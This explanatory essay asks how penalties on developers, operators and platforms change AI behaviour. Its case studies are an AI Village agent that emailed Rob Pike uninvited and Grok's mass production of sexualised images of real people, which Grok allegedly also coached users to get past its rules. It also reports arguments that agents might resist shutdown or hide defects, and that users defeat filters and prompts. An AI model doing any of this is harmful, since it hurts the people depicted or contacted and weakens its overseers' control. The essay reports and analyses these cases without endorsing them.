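# Sanctions on AI developers, operators and platforms as a way of enforcing norms on AI systems

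## What is an indirect sanction on an AI system?

An indirect sanction on an AI system is a consequence that falls on a person, company or account behind the system. It affects the system's behaviour only if that party changes, restricts or withdraws the system. Examples include public outcry, poor user ratings, account bans, the enforcement of terms of service and lawsuits. People usually sanction each other more directly. Someone who breaks a social norm gets a frown or a sharp reply from whoever is nearby, and can behave differently a minute later. Disapproval of an AI system usually has to pass through somebody else, so it may arrive late, fall on the wrong party or never reach the system.

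On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as posting, buying or running code with little supervision of each step, committed a small breach of manners. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It was one of several agents in AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, which had given them the goal of doing random acts of kindness. The agent found the email address of Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, in a public code record and sent him six paragraphs of thanks. Pike responded furiously on social media. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, by the programmer Willison (2025), reconstructs the episode from the project's logs, in which the agent marked the act as complete and went looking for a fourth recipient. The project's page for that week, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!*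 (2025), puts the number of such emails in the hundreds.

A junior employee who had sent these unsolicited emails would soon have received cold replies and a reprimand from the manager, and would have carried the embarrassment into the next job. The agents also got complaints from some of the people they had emailed, but nothing carried over to the model's work elsewhere, and Anthropic's other customers went on using it as before. The change came in AI Village itself, whose co-creator Adam Binksmith said a day later that the team had added an instruction against unsolicited email to the agents' prompt and had sent them a message saying the same.

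### Norms, sanctions and four parties

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, and people disapprove when someone breaks it. Some norms are also laws or written rules, but others, such as the norm against sending strangers automated thank-you messages, so far are not. A sanction is a response to behaviour, either a reward for following a norm or a penalty for breaking one. From here on, "sanction" means a penalty unless stated otherwise. A face-to-face sanction is one that a person applies to another without an intermediary, such as a rebuke, a frown or a refusal to cooperate. It need not happen in person, so an angry email counts.

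Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define sanctions somewhat differently, as utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. On their account the target need not be the one who learns. People who hear through gossip that everyone found a guest's conduct appalling will adjust their own. They also give a formal test of whether an actor is sensitive to a sanction, which in simplified notation runs

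p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

Here a is an action, o is the situation the actor observes, and m is its memory. The altered memory m′ differs from m only in recording that somebody disapproved of a similar action in a similar situation. If the actor is less likely to do a with m′ than with m, it is sensitive to that sanction. The test can apply to a machine because it does not require the actor to feel pain or shame, but the result depends heavily on what m contains.

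Four parties may be involved in an AI system's act. The developer trains the model (Anthropic, in Pike's case). The operator deploys a model or agent for some purpose, as Sage did. The platform is a service on which AI systems act through accounts, here Google, whose Gmail carried the messages. The user is the person who talks to the system or whose task it carries out. Sage was more or less the user too, because it set the goals, but the user is often someone else. For example, a tenant asks an assistant to answer the landlord, the assistant sends something rude in the tenant's name, and the landlord gets angry at the tenant.

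### Why a rebuke does not carry over

A language model's responses depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights so that better responses become more likely. The weights do not change during use. The software gives the model a text, and the model continues it. That text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The developer or operator can edit these instructions without retraining the model.

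A rebuke typed into a conversation becomes part of its text, and so part of m in the formula, which means the rest of that conversation may well improve. The rebuke doesn't carry over to the next conversation, which starts from the same weights and system prompt, or reach other conversations running on the same model at that moment. DeBardeleben (2026) notes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that a call to a language model is often stateless unless developers engineer continuity around it, and that any continuity usually comes from the surrounding infrastructure.

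Memory features are a partial exception. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes modules that store users' corrections and retrieve them when a similar request comes in. One example is a growing record of requests the model misread, stored with the user's clarifications. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory used verdicts on its results and after-the-fact corrections. With the model Mistral Large, its single-trial success was 2.6 times that of a baseline with a static store of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. These gains are in completing tasks, and whether manners would improve as much is a guess. A stored correction also helps only the deployment that stores it, so another company's agent running on the same weights will repeat the offence.

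AI Village shows how hard it can be to tell what changed an agent's behavior. According to AI Digest, after two of the recipients, the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained, the agents changed course and began writing documents about consent-based kindness. Binksmith attributes the change to the new prompt and the team's messages. Neither account separates the effect of the complaints from that of the prompt and messages. If the complaints caused the change, a face-to-face sanction worked on an AI system, in a project whose agents continue their work from one session to the next.

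A norm can therefore enter a system through its instructions or its weights, and Leibo and colleagues think that the two suit different norms. A written rule in a system prompt is quick to add and works well for broad prohibitions, such as a ban on obscenity, but less well for fine distinctions of context. Norms that nobody can state exactly, like how close to stand to someone in conversation, require changes to the network itself. Leibo and colleagues call all the ways of making those changes "expensive and slow", though they also cite evidence that a small, high-quality dataset may be enough to teach a model a community's norms. People very often frown at each other over norms of this unstated sort, so written rules work least well for the norms that face-to-face sanctions mostly enforce.

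### Penalising the AI itself

Penalising an AI agent directly, instead of the people behind it, may not work. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the legal and customary ways of keeping human agents in line would be effective on artificial ones. AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement would deter them, or how stigma would deter an agent that is insensitive to reputation. The agent could be shut down, but this may be disruptive where much depends on it, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist.

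Kolt also objects that incentives remedy bad motives, such as those of a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, whereas an AI agent's problem is often a lack of competence. For example, a customer-service bot might misstate the company's policy when it meets an unfamiliar case, and a fine would not fix that. This seems the stronger of the two objections for everyday breaches. The email to Pike looks similar, since the agent was doing what Sage had asked and evidently did not understand how Pike would react.

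Kolt warns that it may backfire if developers build the missing interests into AI systems. An agent that values its own money has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that values its own freedom has a reason to resist shutdown, one of the main safeguards people have. DeBardeleben adds that such a system might hide its defects to keep its authority.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article that defends holding AI agents liable, responds to the objection that penalties work through fear and pain, which machines lack. It argues that agents are goal-oriented in a purely behaviourist sense, meaning that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. On that view, a penalty need not hurt the agent as long as it stands between the agent and its goal. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only feeling creatures respond to incentives,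 but a weaker one to Kolt, who worries about what agents happen to value and what follows from making them value more. The argument also requires that the same agent still be around when the penalty is applied. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), on the economics of reputation in markets of AI agents, describes how an agent, or whoever controls it, can avoid the penalty by exploiting a good reputation for one large gain and then returning under a new identity. Reputation restrains the agent only while the future business it brings is worth more than that gain minus the cost of starting again.

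Kolt acknowledges in a note that corporations pose a similar puzzle, since they have no feelings either. Fines presumably influence them because people inside stand to lose money or position. For an AI agent, the developer, operator or user stands to lose, and penalising them is an indirect sanction. The agent acts but others bear the consequences, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry and argues removes a restraint before the act. A scientist who considers loosening an accuracy check to get a failed simulation to finish knows that they may be held responsible. An agent may predict that the change will hide an error and still make it, if its deployment rewards finishing strongly enough.

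Leibo and colleagues are more hopeful because they treat disapproval mainly as information. They propose that AI systems learn norms from the same sanctioning signals that people learn from. They find a "sanction now" button inflexible and prefer software that detects disapproval in what people write, in whether they break off a conversation, and in records of what got human members of a forum banned. Further training could use these signals as a reward, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. The system would learn from watching people sanction one another as well as from its own mistakes. It wouldn't need to fear anything, so Kolt's objection about motives doesn't apply, and the approach suits faults of competence fairly well.

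A system that learns norms from criticism is vulnerable because it has to judge which critics to believe. In 2016 a group of users worked together to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to speak offensively, and succeeded. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system should weigh how trustworthy its critics are, and that developers should hold back newly learned norms until they have passed safety checks. Both suggestions are sensible, but the second means that criticism once again has to go through the developer before it changes the system, which takes time.

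### Four steps from breach to changed behaviour

Every indirect sanction works through the same four steps: someone notices the breach, someone traces it to a responsible party, that party suffers a penalty and decides to act, and the fix works. If any step fails, the AI system's behaviour doesn't change.

People may not notice when an AI system breaks a norm. In November 2025 the AI Village team reported that its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most went to addresses that the agents had made up, so nobody was there to be offended.

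Tracing works only if there is someone to address. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that corporations can be addressed through their legal registration, designated agents and headquarters, but that addressing AI agents is more complex. Pike's email was easy to trace because it included the project's name and web address. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) study hard cases, in which an agent runs on scattered hardware and pays its own bills in cryptocurrency. They call the absence of any identifiable party the accountability gap.

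The party then has to care enough to act. No one fined Sage. Binksmith thought the emails had probably wasted minimal time, but said the team acted because Pike had taken them so badly and other people had reacted worse than expected.

The last step is fixing the system. Willison at first thought a new prompt was a poor remedy because Sage could have disabled the agents' email accounts, but then realised that agents with free use of a computer could register new ones elsewhere. Binksmith reported the same day that the agents were complying so far, though this is early evidence and comes from the operator. In other cases the sanctioned party cannot alter the system, a condition that Hu and Rong call the incapacitation gap. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come close to it because the developer cannot recall or alter the copies. Hu and Rong's starkest example, which does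 not involve AI, is the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, whose software kept running after a court sentenced a co-founder to more than five years in prison.

The reliability R of a route is the product of four conditional probabilities:

R = P(noticed) × P(traced | noticed) × P(party acts | traced) × P(fix works | party acts)

Suppose, with invented figures, that people notice 30% of breaches, trace half of those, and get the responsible party to act in 40% of the traced cases, and that half of the resulting fixes succeed. Then R = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03, so three breaches in a hundred lead to a successful fix, even though each step succeeds at least 30% of the time. Perfect detection would raise R only to 0.10, and R can never exceed its smallest factor.

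However, AI systems often repeat the same kind of breach, which partly makes up for a weak chain. If each of a hundred similar breaches had an independent 3% chance of producing a lasting fix, the chance of at least one fix would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Assuming independence is generous, because a step that fails for a persistent reason, such as nobody being able to find the operator, will fail every time.

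### Speed, reliability and targeting

Speed is the time from a violation to changed behaviour. AI Village took about a day counting from the email to Pike, but at least five weeks counting from the November emails, and Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have changed the prompt back then. The count has to start at the violation, because starting at the outcry makes every enforcement route that depends on outcry look faster than it is.

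Reliability (R in the formula) is the share of violations that lead to a lasting change in behaviour. An apology in one conversation does not count if it has no effect on the next.

Targeting is how closely the consequence falls on the party and behaviour at fault, and spares others. The new prompt was well targeted because it forbade unsolicited email but let the agents keep their accounts, which they needed for projects such as running a shop. The anger was less well targeted. The email carried the name Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw several people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

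## How well do sanctions work between people?

People often do not confront someone who breaks a norm. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) surveyed 257 Dutch adults every evening for two weeks. They asked whether anyone had done something wrong that day, to the participant or to somebody else, and how the participant had responded. A breach could range from a friend's lie to a fight in the street. Participants reported at least one in 43% of the 2,888 surveys they completed. By that evening, they had confronted the offender in 35.4% of cases, told someone else in the offender's absence in 44.1%, and avoided the offender in 34.8%. Participants could respond in more than one way, so these figures do not give the share who did nothing.

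Among participants who were there when the breach happened, rather than only hearing about it, the share who confronted the offender rises to 42.6%, about the same as for gossip. Participants also confronted the offender more often when the breach had hurt them personally, when they had more influence over the situation, and when they valued the offender, measured by how much money they would give up so that the offender could have ten euros. When a breach seemed more morally wrong, participants gossiped more and were more likely to avoid the offender, but were slightly less likely to confront them. Molho and colleagues think this is because people fear retaliation from someone who has already behaved badly.

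Molho and colleagues call gossip and avoidance "indirect punishment" because the punisher does not have to face the offender. Sanctions for an AI system's behaviour are indirect in a different sense, because they penalise the developer, operator or platform instead of the system. Gossip and avoidance are direct by that standard, since avoiding a rude colleague penalises that colleague, and gossip penalises whoever misbehaved even though it needs other people to pass it on.

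Molho and colleagues acknowledge that the diary figures may be too high, because people who expect a question every evening may notice more breaches and intervene more often. The mix of responses may also differ in other countries. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, a survey of 22,863 people, found that people consider gossip more appropriate in countries where they consider physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate.

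### Strangers in public places

Confrontation is much rarer between strangers. In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) staged 300 breaches of two norms in the main subway station in Athens and recorded how the nearest passenger reacted. In half of them, an experimenter stood on the left of an escalator, blocking people who wanted to walk up. The passenger behind counted as enforcing the norm only if they insisted after the experimenter ignored their first request to move. In the other half, an experimenter threw a ball of paper or a plastic bottle on the floor a few metres ahead of a passenger. Passengers enforced the escalator norm in 29 of 150 cases (19.3%) and the littering norm in 6 of 150 (4%).

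People stay silent even about violations that bother them. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis also surveyed 150 passengers, and 91% of those asked about littering said it would bother them, compared with 45% of those asked about the escalator. Yet people enforced the littering norm less than the escalator norm. Among those who would be bothered but would say nothing, 61% gave fear of the violator's reaction as a reason. The fear has some basis. A pensioner in Munich was severely beaten after asking two teenagers to stop smoking in a subway station.

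Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that this fear also explains the gap between the two norms. Everyone knows not to litter, so a person who does it openly looks like someone who disregards others and might become hostile, whereas someone on the wrong side of an escalator may just be new to the subway. Self-interest also explains a little of the gap, since 5 of the 23 escalator enforcers who gave their reasons said only that they were in a hurry. People also overestimate their own courage. In the survey, 18.7% of those asked about littering said they would confront the litterer, more than four times the share who did so in the experiment.

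*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes an experiment at two railway stations in Cologne, where actors threw either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish onto the platform near a lone passenger. Of the 404 passengers, 14.9% objected to the cup and 14.4% to the bag, and their objections to the bag were no harsher. Other passengers at the stations judged the bag to be worse. Among those who would be bothered but stay silent, 67% cited fear of retaliation in the case of the bag and 54% in the case of the cup.

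In half of the Cologne trials, the actor dropped a pack of books some seconds after littering. About 12% of passengers helped her pick them up, compared with 43% in an earlier experiment at the same place in which nobody had littered. Roughly three in ten passengers therefore seem to have withheld help they would otherwise have given, about three times the share who said anything to her in those trials. Withholding help is safer than speaking up, but it probably teaches less, because the person who littered may not connect the lack of help with the littering.

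*Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports that strangers do not reward people who take the riskier course of confronting a violator. People also seldom intervene in places that have already deteriorated, according to the British Psychological Society's summary of an international repeat of the littering experiment.

### Punishment without fear of retaliation

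Far more people punish when the target cannot easily hit back. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play a game for money in groups of four. In each round every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. If g is a player's own contribution and G is the group's total, the player earned

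20 − g + 0.4G

Each token a player gave to the project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. The group therefore earned the most when everyone gave all their tokens, but each player earned the most by giving none, because a player got back only 0.4 tokens for each one given. Economists call this a public goods game, and a player who benefits from the others' contributions without contributing a free rider.

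In one condition the round ended there. In the other, players saw what each group member had given and could assign one another punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. Punishers also paid, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds. The experimenters reshuffled the others after every round, so that a player who punished someone would rarely benefit from that person's better behaviour later. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

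| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players who received punishment points for giving less than their full 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89% of cases in the fixed groups and 78% in the reshuffled ones. The average increase was about four tokens. But in the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. Fixed groups with punishment were earning more than those without it by the fourth round, and reshuffled groups by the ninth.

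People seem much more willing to punish in these experiments than the passengers in Athens and Cologne were. One reason is that Fehr and Gächter's players learned only how many points they had received in total, not who had assigned them, so nobody could take revenge on a particular punisher. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis cite a similar experiment by Nikiforakis in which 89.6% of participants punished when retaliation was impossible, but only 68.8% when it was possible. Even the lower figure is far above the rates in the subway. However, this comparison exaggerates the difference, because participants have several rounds in which to punish somebody at least once, while a passenger has a few seconds. Most everyday sanctions also cost the offender no money. In similar games, points that only express disapproval still raise contributions, but by less than points that reduce earnings.

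### Punishing the people who cooperate

Some players in these games punish others who have done nothing wrong by the group's standards. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable sets of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. This antisocial punishment was strong enough in some places to wipe out the gain in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those who did a lot of it, unlike students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich.

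The problem also occurs outside the first of those lists. Using the same data, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis calculated the share of punishments that went to people who had given less than their peers' average. It was 62.8% in Athens, 61.7% in Nottingham and 69.9% in Zurich, so at least three punishments in ten in each city went to people who were not free riding by that measure. These figures count every punishment equally, however heavy it was, which may be why Athens looks similar to the other two cities. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players who gave more than the average received some punishment points, but far fewer than those who gave less.

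Fehr and Gächter gathered several explanations from a questionnaire for why some players paid to penalise generous ones. Some may have made a mistake, or thought that even an above-average contribution was too low. Others wanted to earn more than the rest of the group. Free riders who expected punishment sometimes punished the cooperators, and players who had been penalised in one round might take revenge in the next on whoever seemed likely to have done it. Since nobody could identify the punishers, players could easily take revenge on the wrong person.

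Punishment can also go badly when the punisher gains from it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes a game in which one player could share money with a second, and a third could take money from the first as punishment. Cooperation became less stable when the third player earned a bonus for punishing. Most people who had only read the rules expected the opposite, and 63% thought the second player would do better with a paid punisher. A sanction that falls only on the person who broke a norm may still do harm if the norm is harmful. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives norms of sexual purity as an example.

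### Certainty, severity and swiftness

Whether the threat of a penalty deters someone may depend on how likely the penalty is (its certainty), how bad it is (its severity) and how soon it comes (its swiftness). If people simply weigh costs against benefits, certainty and severity combine in a simple condition. A penalty of size s that comes with probability p deters a breach worth b to the offender if

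p × s > b

Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups easily met this condition. Players received about 0.42 extra punishment points for each token they gave below the others' average. Suppose the other three players each give 17 tokens. A player who also gives 17 earns 30.2 tokens, while one who gives only 7 earns 36.2 before punishment. The ten-token shortfall draws about four punishment points, which take away 40% of the 36.2 tokens and leave 21.7, less than the player would have earned by giving 17.

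In the Athens subway, a litterer with one witness had about a 4% chance of being rebuked. To deter littering, a rebuke would therefore have to be about 25 times as unpleasant as carrying the bottle to a bin. It might well be, since finding a bin is little trouble. But only a litterer who knew the odds and minded being rebuked would make that calculation. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis still describe the Athens stations as noticeably free of litter. Cleaners are part of the reason. People who have absorbed a norm also feel guilt or shame at breaking it, whether or not anyone objects. NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment* quotes Nikiforakis as saying that fear of punishment is "almost certainly not the entire story". Rebukes from strangers probably reinforce a restraint that most people already have, and would do much less to deter someone who lacked it.

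Punishment increased with the size of the violation in the laboratory but not in Cologne. Fehr and Gächter's players assigned more points for larger shortfalls, so a free rider could reduce the penalty by giving a little more. In Cologne, dropping the bag drew no more objections than dropping the cup, and the objections were no harsher, so a person who had already decided to litter had no extra reason to litter less. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that punishment by strangers may not deter large violations, and they see this as a reason why societies develop formal institutions to keep order.

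Swiftness is the hardest of these to judge, because none of the experiments compared a prompt penalty with a late one. Fehr and Gächter's players received their penalty points within the same round and changed their behaviour in the next. They may have responded so well because the penalty came quickly, but it was also fairly predictable, and they could see what it was for.

### How face-to-face sanctions score

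Face-to-face sanctions can come within seconds of a breach or days later. Passengers who enforced the escalator norm in Athens did so within about eight seconds, after which the experimenter would have moved aside anyway. When Molho and colleagues asked their participants about the same breaches one to two weeks later, the participants reported confronting the offender in the days after the breach in about a quarter of cases.

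Reliability is much lower. A witness standing next to the offender can easily see the breach and who is responsible, so reliability depends almost entirely on whether the witness speaks up and whether the offender then changes. Among the Athens passengers, 11.7% enforced either norm, and players in reshuffled groups gave more after a punishment in 78% of cases. Multiplying these gives about 9% for strangers. Molho's participants witnessed breaches by friends, relatives and colleagues as well as strangers, and 42.6% of them confronted the offender. Multiplying that by the 89% from the fixed groups gives about 38%. Both estimates are rough and probably too high, because they assume that a rebuke works as well as a fine and treat giving more in the next round of a game as a lasting change. The field experiments cannot supply a better figure because the violators were actors.

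Having several witnesses improves the odds that someone will object. If ten people saw someone litter and each had an independent 4% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. In practice, each witness may leave it to the others, since everyone gains from a clean platform but only the person who speaks up risks a quarrel.

Sanctions are well targeted when a witness confronts the right person, who then learns what the fault was while everyone else is left alone. Gossip and withheld help also affect the offender, who may not learn the reason for them. The experiments on antisocial punishment show that a sizeable minority of penalties can go to people who have behaved well, at least when the punishers are anonymous. Molho's participants were less likely to confront an offender who had more influence over the situation than they did, so the people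 best able to do harm may be confronted least often.

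## Does public outcry change what a model does?

Public outcry can change an AI system within hours if a company runs the model on its own servers. But the company chooses the fix, which is often quick and partial. Unlike the passengers in the Athens subway, people who complain about a chatbot online risk very little, and thousands can complain at once. The company may still laugh them off, as Elon Musk did at first when people used his chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs.

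### What a company can do in response

A company that decides to act has roughly six options. The times below are rough estimates, counted from that decision, not the violation.

| Response | Time needed | Side effects | How it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to a day | May shift answers on unrelated subjects | The next edit can undo it, and users can sometimes talk the model out of it |
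| Add a filter | Hours to weeks | Blocks harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Users find wordings that get past it |
| Restrict a feature | Hours to days | Takes the feature away from people who used it properly | The company restores it once attention fades |
| Roll back | Hours to days | Loses the newer version's improvements | The next release may bring the fault back |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | May change other behaviour unpredictably | Later training can weaken it |
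| Withdraw the product | Hours to days | Ends every use, good and bad | The company relaunches it |

Editing the system prompt is a fast way to change what a model does, but a bad edit can do harm just as fast. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days the chatbot was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line soon after the outcry began, but a similar line could presumably bring the behaviour back.

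A filter is a separate program that checks requests or outputs and blocks some of them. It can block correct outputs along with wrong ones. In 2015 a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google stopped the app from applying the label to anything. When *The New York Times* tested the app in 2023, a search for gorillas still found none, which suggests that in eight years Google never trusted the underlying system enough to lift the filter.

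Restricting a feature usually affects more people. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, after users mocked its images of ethnically diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and didn't begin to restore it until August. Rolling back a model is about as quick as restricting a feature. OpenAI did this in April 2025 to remove a flattering version of GPT-4o. Withdrawing a system entirely can also be quick. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of launch.

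Retraining takes longest because the developer has to collect examples, run the training and test the result. It also best suits the unstated norms that, according to Leibo and colleagues, written instructions handle poorly. Its effects are fairly durable but not permanent. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) found that further training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

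When a company changes a hosted model, the change reaches all its users at once because all their requests go to the company's servers. Rebukes between people, by contrast, correct one offender at a time. However, system prompts and filters belong to a particular product, so a company that offers one model through a social network, an app and a website has to fix each product separately.

Public outcry does not change existing copies of an open-weight model. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported child sexual abuse material in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, and recommended that sites stop distributing versions without added safeguards. Runway removed the model from its page on the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2024, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies and could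 still share them.

### The Grok images

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users can mention the account under somebody's photo and ask for an edited version, which Grok posts publicly. They can also make images privately on Grok's own app and website.

- May 2025: Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that Grok produced sexually explicit images when X users wrote requests such as "take off her clothes", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026).
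- 28 December 2025: Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. This date comes from the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing by a European non-profit that studies AI systems.
- 31 December: Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests exploded.
- 2 January 2026: Musk posted laugh-cry emojis in response to such images, as Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* describes. French authorities opened an investigation.
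- 3 January: Musk and X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.
- 5 January: The British media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users. A European Commission spokesman called the images illegal and "disgusting", Fortune (2026) reported.
- 8–9 January: The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. X limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers, but the separate app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
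- 10–12 January: Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- 14 January: California's attorney general opened another. Late that day X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for anyone, subscribers included. X also said it would stop all its users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.
- 26 January: The Commission announced its own investigation.

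By mid-October Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not yet issued a provisional view on whether X broke the law. The Commission's case was still open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) criticised X's risk assessments in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk.

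In November Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue the company over these images, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. SpaceX had bought the company in February and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company says it tightened its protections promptly once it learned of the misuse.

### How many images?

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) give the best count in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from a firm that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised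 images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images. It classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, but it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to an estimated total of 23,000. Sampling error alone makes that total uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. The sample does not support Vergnolle's claim of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, because the group did not establish how many of the images were illegal.

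Limiting the feature to subscribers probably cut the number of images substantially without ruling out any kind of image. Before the change, verified users made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. If they continued at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "insulting" that people could still use the feature if they paid.

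The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half of those AI Forensics sampled in late December to fewer than 10% on 13–14 January. X did not announce the wider block until late on the 14th, so it had probably begun filtering earlier. NPR noticed on 12 January that Grok had stopped making public images of scantily clad women, though it still sometimes produced images of men in bikinis.

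None of this removed the pictures already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that even deleted ones could be opened through their direct web addresses.

### Tests after the block

The block worked badly outside the public account. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests made between 14 and 16 January, including 31 in which the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. It complied with 29 of 43 requests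 made on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

The chatbot complied with 82% of requests in the first round and 67% in the second, but with so few requests the drop could easily be chance. Some first-round prompts may also have come before the block, which X announced that same week. The second round is better evidence of whether the block worked, and the chatbot still complied with most requests two weeks after the announcement.

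On X itself, Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A filter that bans a type of garment is easy to write and to get around, and it does not check for consent, which was the norm people cared about.

Ofcom says that xAI also introduced restrictions on the separate app and website in January, after Ofcom raised the matter, to stop people generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. This is hard to reconcile with the Reuters results, or with AI Forensics' finding on 20 January that Grok could still sexualise images of individuals. Perhaps the restrictions covered only some countries or did not work well.

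Months later, an investigation found explicit images still on the platform, as International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported in June 2026. Virginia's investigators say that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to evade them, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. This is so far only an allegation in a lawsuit.

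The public account changed about two weeks after the surge of images began, but about eight months after Koltai first drew attention to the behaviour. The December apology made no visible difference, since the surge began three days later.

### Was it the outcry or the threat of fines?

The order of events suggests that threats of sanctions mattered more than public outcry. While X faced mainly angry users and journalists, Musk joked and the company blamed the people making the requests. X restricted the feature to subscribers around the deadline Ofcom had set, and announced the wider block two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation. By then, two countries had already blocked Grok. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that the investigation could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, or to a court order blocking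 X in Britain.

The dates don't settle whether public outcry caused the changes, because the outcry was growing over the same fortnight. Where the changes applied is better evidence. People in many countries were angry about the images, but X limited part of its block to "jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to its statement as quoted by DW. Later in the year, after more talks with Ofcom, the company stopped the separate Grok service from generating or showing pornography, but only for people with British internet addresses. If the company had been responding to general disapproval, it would have had little reason to limit these changes by country.

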